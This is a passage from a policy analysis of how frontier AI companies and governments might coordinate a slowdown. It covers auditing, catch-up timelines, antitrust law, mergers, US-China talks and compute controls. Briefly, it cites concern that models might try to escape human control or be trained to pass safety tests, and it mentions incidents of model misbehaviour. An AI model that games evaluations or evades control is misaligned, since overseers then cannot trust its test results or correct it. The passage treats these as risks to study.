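The records would be useful only if auditors agreed on what counts as capability work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) note that the most robust rule would count everything an AI company does, but would also limit safety research and public access to models. They therefore prefer a narrower definition that still errs on the side of counting too much, since missing real capability work would harm a slowdown more than including some harmless work.

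Auditors would find it harder still to judge whether safeguards are good enough, which is the condition for passing one of OpenAI's limits. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that much of the talk about verification is premature. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and training may teach a model to do well on the tests companies use. An auditor could confirm that a company waited sixty days or used a fifth of its computing power on capability, but the science needed to confirm that its model is safe barely exists.

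An agreement is easier to audit when only a few companies join it. Three companies, for example, have only three sets of records and might share one team of auditors. However, limiting the number of companies doesn't improve the measurements that the audits rely on.

### How long the outsiders would let the leaders wait

The leading companies can pause for a time without losing their lead, because the best outsider must first catch up. The best open-weight model trailed by about three months in early December 2026, so its developer would catch up after about 93 days if it kept advancing at the pace the leaders had set before they paused. According to Faisal, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November, which is well within that limit.

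However, the leaders can use each day of their lead only once. If each six-week delay set them back by its full length, two in a row would use 84 of the 93 days, and a third would put the outsider ahead. The leaders would have to regain ground between pauses, which may be difficult if the point of pausing is to advance more slowly.

Outsiders may also change pace during the pause. One that moved 50% faster would catch up in 62 days, and one that slowed to half speed would take 186. Outsiders could speed up by gaining customers and researchers who left the leaders. In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows, the others may race harder. But followers that copy the leaders' work would slow down. Nobody has yet observed a long pause by all the leaders, so the size of these effects is a guess.

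The lag between the leaders' released models and those of outsiders may understate how much time the leaders have. 凤凰网 describes three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November, that the company had not released by early December. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. But outsiders can hold back models too, so the leaders would have to plan without knowing how capable a rival's best model is.

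The available time also depends on the field. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October, so the leaders could hold back their most dangerous hacking abilities for longer than their models' general abilities. But Moonshot's model had the best score of any measured that month on a test of practical command-line work, so the leaders had no lead there. A limit on one dangerous ability could therefore last longer than a general pause, provided companies could train a model in other areas without improving the restricted ability.

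Which companies join a pause matters as much as how long it lasts. OpenAI and Anthropic are so close that if only one of them paused, the other would take the lead. If both paused without Google, the nearest company outside the agreement would be much closer behind them than Moonshot is. The three companies behind the standards authority are therefore a more plausible core for a slowdown than any two of them, although Meta and SpaceXAI would still be outside it, and nobody has reliably estimated how far behind they are.

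Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear losing the lead to China if they slow down alone. A short pause by the three leading companies would not give China the lead, because Chinese developers are currently too far behind to catch up in that time. An open-ended pause eventually would, unless Chinese developers joined it or could not advance without the leading companies' models to learn from.

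### The competition-law problem

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman saw no need to wait for one. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei publicly called for a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

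The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals can independently make the same decision without breaking it, so the subscribers would need more than similar statements to prove an agreement. OpenAI had been considering a slowdown before Amodei spoke. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that Altman had told staff the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. A plaintiff could call this a step towards an agreement, while OpenAI could argue that it shows none yet existed.

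Recent changes in the companies' behaviour are just as ambiguous. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that when OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic saw no need to do the same. By late September, both companies had reported slowing some reinforcement learning. Cotra links the slowdowns to a series of incidents in which models misbehaved, which would explain the similar decisions even if there was no deal.

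The US Supreme Court held in 1961, in a case between railways and truckers, that competitors may jointly ask the government for rules that restrict competition. AI companies therefore face less antitrust risk when they publicly call for regulation together than when they privately promise each other to delay a model.

A good motive does not necessarily excuse such a promise. In 1978 the court ruled against a professional society that forbade engineers to bid against one another on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Developers that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would make a similar argument, although they could try to distinguish a rule about testing from one about prices.

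An industry can also use cooperation to avoid protecting the public. In 1969 the largest American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. Regulators therefore have reason to ask whether companies that agree on the pace of research are delaying a technology's dangers or its benefits.

Felstead identifies four ways in which cooperation on AI safety might lead to an antitrust case: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and exchanging sensitive information. Felstead also argues that fear of a lawsuit can prevent useful cooperation even when the fear has little legal basis. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination current law allows.

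Felstead surveys two remedies, new legislation and clearer guidance from regulators. The legislation could be modeled on existing laws that protect joint research and information sharing. One such law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to weigh the benefits of a qualifying research venture against its harm to competition. It also limits the damages a venture may have to pay if it has notified the government.

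When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust specialists for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would reassure companies about how the government intends to enforce the law, but customers could still sue, as the chatbot subscribers did, because only Congress can change what the Sherman Act forbids.

The government could grant a narrow antitrust waiver using powers Congress has already given it. Under the Defense Production Act, companies have a defence in antitrust cases for carrying out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. In 2020 the government used the act to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. It is uncertain whether the act could justify a slowdown in AI research. Trump has also dismissed warnings about the technology's dangers as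 "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times.

### Easier to form, easier to sue

Three companies can meet, bargain and check one another more easily than twelve can. But market leaders acting together also have more power over customers, which strengthens an antitrust case against them. If three small developers agreed to delay their models, by contrast, customers could use another company's.

Until 2024, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to Felstead. Under these guidelines, the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together had no more than a fifth of the market. They also would not normally challenge a research collaboration if at least three other independent groups could do comparable work. Neither assurance covered plainly illegal agreements such as price fixing.

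By this reasoning, developers outside the agreement make a pause legally safer but less effective. If several of them could soon match the leaders, customers would still have alternatives, but the pause would do little to keep dangerous models off the market. The pause would work if no other developer could match the leaders, but the leaders would then have the power that antitrust law is meant to control.

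In the stable club of two firms, each keeps its test because it expects that if it stopped, the other would stop too. A plaintiff could use evidence of that understanding in court to prove an agreement. Pachocki's plan for companies to adopt limits individually carries less legal risk, because a company can announce a limit and keep to it whatever its rivals do. But a limit that doesn't depend on what rivals do gives them no reason to reciprocate.

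A written rule approved by the government would reduce this conflict. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, called for common measurements and incident reports, and for national standards compatible with international ones under American leadership. If a regulator set the limits, companies would be obeying a law instead of keeping a deal with competitors, but they would depend on the government to act.

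### The companies left out

Smaller developers worry that the leaders will write rules to suit themselves. On 13 September Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Canada's Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs safeguards, but objects to the leaders deciding what those safeguards are and who takes part. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the warnings behind the slowdown irresponsible. NVIDIA sells chips to many of the competing developers, so it would probably lose sales if they slowed down.

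The leaders reply that they want to keep competing. OpenAI says that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power. Altman and Brockman say that shared rules would stop careful laboratories from falling behind careless ones, and that OpenAI's pause in September had "a real competitive cost". Hassabis defends industry funding on practical grounds, because testing the most powerful models requires expertise and computing power that few other organizations can pay for.

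Gomez's objection applies more strongly to the standards authority than to the capability limits. A limit set near the most capable models would constrain the leaders first, while a company well behind them could carry on as before and might even gain customers. Dean and Larsen also consider how to apply their scheme only to companies at the frontier. The cost of tests, audits and reports, however, does not shrink in proportion to a company's sales. A $10 million review would take 10 per cent of annual revenue from a company with sales of $100 million, but only 0.025 per cent from one with sales of $40 billion.

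The authority could address this by basing its fees on revenue, exempting models far from the frontier and giving smaller developers a vote. Opening its procedures might also help its legal position. A 2004 law limits the antitrust damages a standards organization can face if it is open, balances the interests involved and allows appeals, but the law does not limit the damages its members can face. A body run by three companies for themselves would have trouble meeting those conditions. But if Cohere, Meta and others had real influence over its decisions, the founders would again need the consent of firms that stand to lose less than they do from a careless rival and more from an expensive test.

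## Proposals to reduce the number of parties

An agreement among the three leading companies would not bind other developers. Some proposals avoid this problem by having fewer parties from the start. A merger reduces the number of competitors and removes the absorbed company's reasons to race. An agreement between two governments reduces the number of negotiators, because two states negotiate instead of many firms, but all the firms remain in the race.

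| Proposal | Frontier developers afterwards | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Merger of two leaders | One fewer | The two companies, and the authorities that review mergers |
| Joint project that replaces all others | One | Every state able to host a rival |
| Promise to stop competing and assist a rival | One fewer | The company that stops and the project it joins |
| US-China agreement | The same number | Two governments |
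| Control through chips and data centres | The same number at first | A few suppliers, or the governments that regulate them |

### Mergers and joint projects

If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, the number of developers known to be within 100 days of the best model would fall from four to three. The merger would have a larger effect on the leader's margin, because the two companies are almost level on capability tests and Google is some way behind. The merged company could therefore take more precautions without losing its lead. Moonshot would be no further behind than before, so the time available for a long pause would not change.

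A merger would also avoid the law against collusion. In 1984 the US Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot illegally conspire with each other. A company that owned both laboratories could therefore slow them both without making an agreement with a competitor. But the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and regulators would have an obvious reason to challenge a merger of the two companies at the top of most capability rankings.

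Disputes about control have also kept developers apart. According to OpenAI, its early talks with Elon Musk about a for-profit company failed because the others involved thought nobody should have absolute control of it. Musk then suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla, which he saw as the only way it could hope to rival Google. He left in February 2018, planning to build a competitor inside Tesla, and founded xAI five years later. This is one side's account of a dispute that went to court. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman, The Information reported that directors had approached Dario Amodei about a merger with Anthropic, which he declined.

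Fear that one person or company would control AI has helped create new developers. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. A merger reduces the number of developers only if the people who object to it stay or cannot raise the money to start another company.

A joint project could reduce the number of developers to one. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other advanced AI development. This would work only if every country with enough chips joined or obeyed the ban, so the proposal requires a broad agreement among states before it can remove the need for an agreement among companies.

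Other public projects would add a developer. In the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a government-sponsored project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and make private firms more cautious, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Switzerland is now pursuing something similar, according to the article. The benefit comes from the new developer's priorities, despite the added competition. Dziuda, one of the three economists, also suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities.

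Critics of consolidation worry most about concentrated power. A sole developer could decide who may use the most capable AI and on what terms, and a government that controlled the developer could use it against its opponents. Supporters reply that a project owned by many states could have voting rules, inspectors and guaranteed access for its members. They can also argue that a race may end with a single winner with none of these limits, but this depends on the race having a decisive end. So far, followers have stayed within months of the leaders, so competition may keep power more dispersed than supporters assume.

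Consolidation would also remove rivals that find one another's mistakes. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, which a merged company would have had less reason to do. If each rival had an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing and reporting a serious fault, the chance that at least one would do so would be 76 per cent with four rivals and 30 per cent with one. Public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which have no competing product to sell, could take over this work. But they would depend on a single company for access, and an employee who wanted to expose a problem would have no other frontier developer to work for afterwards.

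### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A company can also leave the race voluntarily. In its charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

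The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It does not name an outside judge to decide whether a rival is close to building AGI or careful enough to deserve help.

More than one project could meet the condition, and the charter does not say which of them OpenAI should assist. For example, two rivals would both qualify if each had a 60 per cent chance of success within two years. The promise is also hard to apply in a close race. If OpenAI and Anthropic had both made this promise, and each believed it was slightly ahead, neither would stop competing.

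OpenAI still had the charter on its website in August 2026, and it is not publicly known to have withdrawn the promise or acted on it. But Altman (2026) did not repeat the promise in *Our principles*, published that April. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before proceeding further. Companies could do this and then go back to competing. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. Altman did not write that the principles replaced the charter, so the promise may still formally apply, but it probably no longer guides the company's plans.

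OpenAI would also give up far more by keeping the promise now than it would have in 2018, when it was a non-profit laboratory with little to sell. It now has a huge business, and its investors would have strong reasons to oppose handing its researchers and computing power to a competitor.

The promise also conflicts with a recent blog post by Altman. Euronews quotes him comparing AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and arguing that the solution is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. Assisting the leading project would bring one group closer to having it. In the promise's defense, OpenAI was supposed to care more about the outcome than about who achieved it. An open letter from the campaign Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". The charter also limited OpenAI's help to projects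 that shared its values. But OpenAI would have to judge those values before the project succeeded, and it would have little power to correct a mistake after giving up its own position.

### Two governments in place of fifteen companies

Governments could instead negotiate for the companies under their control. Of the fifteen developers known to be training their own large models in mid-2025, six were American and seven were Chinese, so the United States and China could together bind all but France's Mistral and Saudi Arabia's Aramco. Talks between two governments involve only one pair of parties that might distrust each other, compared with 105 pairs among fifteen companies.

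Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in May 2026. US and Chinese officials then held talks on AI before Xi visited Washington in September. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described these as the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

The summit's results on AI were brief. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "artificial intelligence". The next exchange was due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,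 noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

These steps involve sharing information about threats, the least demanding level of cooperation, but they could still be useful. If an AI system attacked a power grid without its makers intending it, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups it set up because they could stop disputes from escalating.

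The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Trump said, without defining the term, that they had discussed superintelligence. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

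| Subject | Where it appears | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | White House fact sheet, September | Its powers and agenda |
| Channel for incidents | White House fact sheet, September | What counts as an incident |
| Guardrails | Press reports of the Shenzhen meeting, November | What they would require |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's interview, November | Which decisions, and how anyone would check |

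No item in the table limits how fast companies develop AI or requires them to test their models. By December 2026 the two states had agreed to talk, but they had not agreed to restrain their developers.

### Why two states may still fail to agree

The two-player dilemma applies to governments as well as companies. A state that prefers a joint slowdown to a race may still want to race if it doubts that the other state will slow down.

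The American lead over China makes the terms of a pause harder to settle. If both countries paused on the same day, the United States would keep its lead, which was about three months in December, judging by Moonshot's best public model. China might insist on catching up first, but then the United States would lose the advantage that made a pause seem safe. A similar dispute helped defeat the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first.

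The governments also fear different things. After American companies warned in September that AI might destroy humanity, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay that did not mention extinction. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke 2026) reports that Chen's main concern was the use of deepfakes and influence operations to disrupt social stability, and his second was cyberattacks. Both governments could support work against cyberattacks, but Chen's essay gives little reason to expect China to make sacrifices for a pause meant to prevent loss of control.

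Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A pause would need a shared way to check compliance, which Kratsios might regard as such a drift. BigGo Finance reported that the United States also tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China shortly before the Shenzhen meeting.

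Having only two parties can raise the stakes, because each knows who will win if it loses. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when all capabilities are public and capability counts four times as much as cutting corners, the risk of disaster is 23 per cent for two teams with maximum enmity and 17 per cent for three teams with half that enmity. Replacing several commercial rivals with two hostile states could therefore increase the danger.

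Supporters of talks can point out that hostile states have limited dangerous weapons before. The United States and the Soviet Union capped the number of missile launchers each could have in 1972, when each could count the other's launchers by satellite. But the Soviet Union also joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme, which was easier to hide because laboratories have many peaceful uses. AI has something in common with both cases, because satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

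The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) makes a more modest case for talks. It argues that the two countries can make the race safer even if the United States does not trust China, share frontier models with it or slow its own development. Cooperation on incidents and hacking seems achievable on those terms, but this approach gives up on a pause, the goal for which reducing the number of negotiators would help most.

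### What each government can enforce at home

An agreement between governments would restrain AI only if each government could control its own companies. The number of developers still matters when one violation could cause a disaster, because somebody has to supervise each of them. If each of the thirteen American and Chinese developers independently had a 95 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obeyed would be 51 per cent.

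The US government has strong control over chip exports but weaker control over domestic AI development. Congress has not passed any of the three bills that would let a federal regulator block dangerous models, and the September accord relies on companies to police themselves. Trump could promise China limits that American law does not require companies to follow. His successor could also abandon the promise, as Trump abandoned the 2023 reporting rules.

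China's government can act against a company more quickly. It already requires security assessments for many public chatbots, and in 2020 regulators halted the share listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. But the government may not want to stop a developer, because officials have to weigh safety against catching up with the United States. Foreign inspectors would also have trouble telling whether a company was disobeying the government or had its secret permission.

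Neither government can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. An agreement covering future training would leave existing copies in use, including in countries that had not joined.

Countries outside the talks may object to two powers setting the rules for everyone. Chinese state media emphasised that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 nations in July, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Defenders of a bilateral agreement can reply that it would begin with the countries whose developers pose most of the danger, and that others could join later. Until they did, Mistral and any new developer elsewhere would have more to gain from a pause than the developers bound by it.

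### Chips and data centres

A third approach would put requirements on the few companies that supply computing power. Only ASML, of the Netherlands, sells the most advanced machines for printing chips. TSMC, of Taiwan, makes most leading AI chips, and NVIDIA designs most of those for sale. A few cloud providers, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out much of the computing power that developers do not own.

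Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues make the case for this approach in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Chips are countable, suppliers can refuse to provide them, few companies can make them, and large clusters of them are easier to detect than software. Ideas and data have none of these features to the same degree.

| Supplier | What it can observe | What it can withhold |
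|---|---|---|
| Makers of chip-printing machines | Which factories could produce advanced chips | New machines, parts and repairs |
| Chip designers and manufacturers | Who orders chips and how many | New chips and software support |
| Data-centre operators | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | Access, within minutes |

Data-centre operators have the most immediate power over developers, because chip makers cannot easily take back chips they have sold. If chip makers stopped all sales, the developers with the most chips could continue for years, while newcomers could not start. This would protect the leaders from competition without slowing them much.

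An operator can see that a customer is using thousands of chips at once, but it may not know what the customer is using them for, especially if the customer encrypts its work. A developer could also divide a project among several operators, who would have to pool their records to notice. Part of the coordination problem would then return, this time among the operators.

Efficient training makes smaller clusters harder to ignore. The number of chips multiplied by the number of days is roughly

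*C* / (*s* × *u* × 86,400)

where *C* is the number of operations needed, *s* is a chip's maximum speed per second and *u* is the fraction of that speed it achieves. NVIDIA's H100, a leading chip in 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 100 days. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 chips in about two months. A rule aimed at clusters of 20,000 chips would have missed it.

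The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance also falls as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. A fixed threshold would then miss models it was meant to catch, and lowering it to keep up would cover more companies and universities every year.

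Openly released models weaken control further, because their users do not need to train them. A single server with eight high-memory chips can run DeepSeek-V3. Suppliers could not monitor every server of that size without also monitoring a large share of ordinary business computing.

American export controls have put withholding chips to the test, but the results are ambiguous. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese developers have still stayed within a few months of the lead, though they might have been closer without the controls. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times expect more restrictions to push the country's firms towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, each new restriction gives China another reason to build suppliers that the United States cannot influence.

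The suppliers also have their own interests. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent computing power to developers while building their own models, and NVIDIA trains models and profits when its customers race. A supplier could use a safety rule to obstruct a competitor, and a government could use one to punish a company it disliked. The United States and China also both depend on TSMC, which raises the stakes of their dispute over Taiwan.

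Supporters reply that a public regulator could set the rules, publish the thresholds and hear appeals, so that suppliers would not decide whom to serve. Unlike a merger, computing limits would leave every developer in business and able to keep exposing its rivals' failures. But in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, such limits can increase the danger when there are only a few firms.

Suppliers may be more useful for checking an agreement between governments than for replacing one. If the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs, operators' records could help each country show the other how its biggest clusters were being used. The two governments would first have to agree on who could inspect those records, and neither has publicly offered to let the other inspect them.
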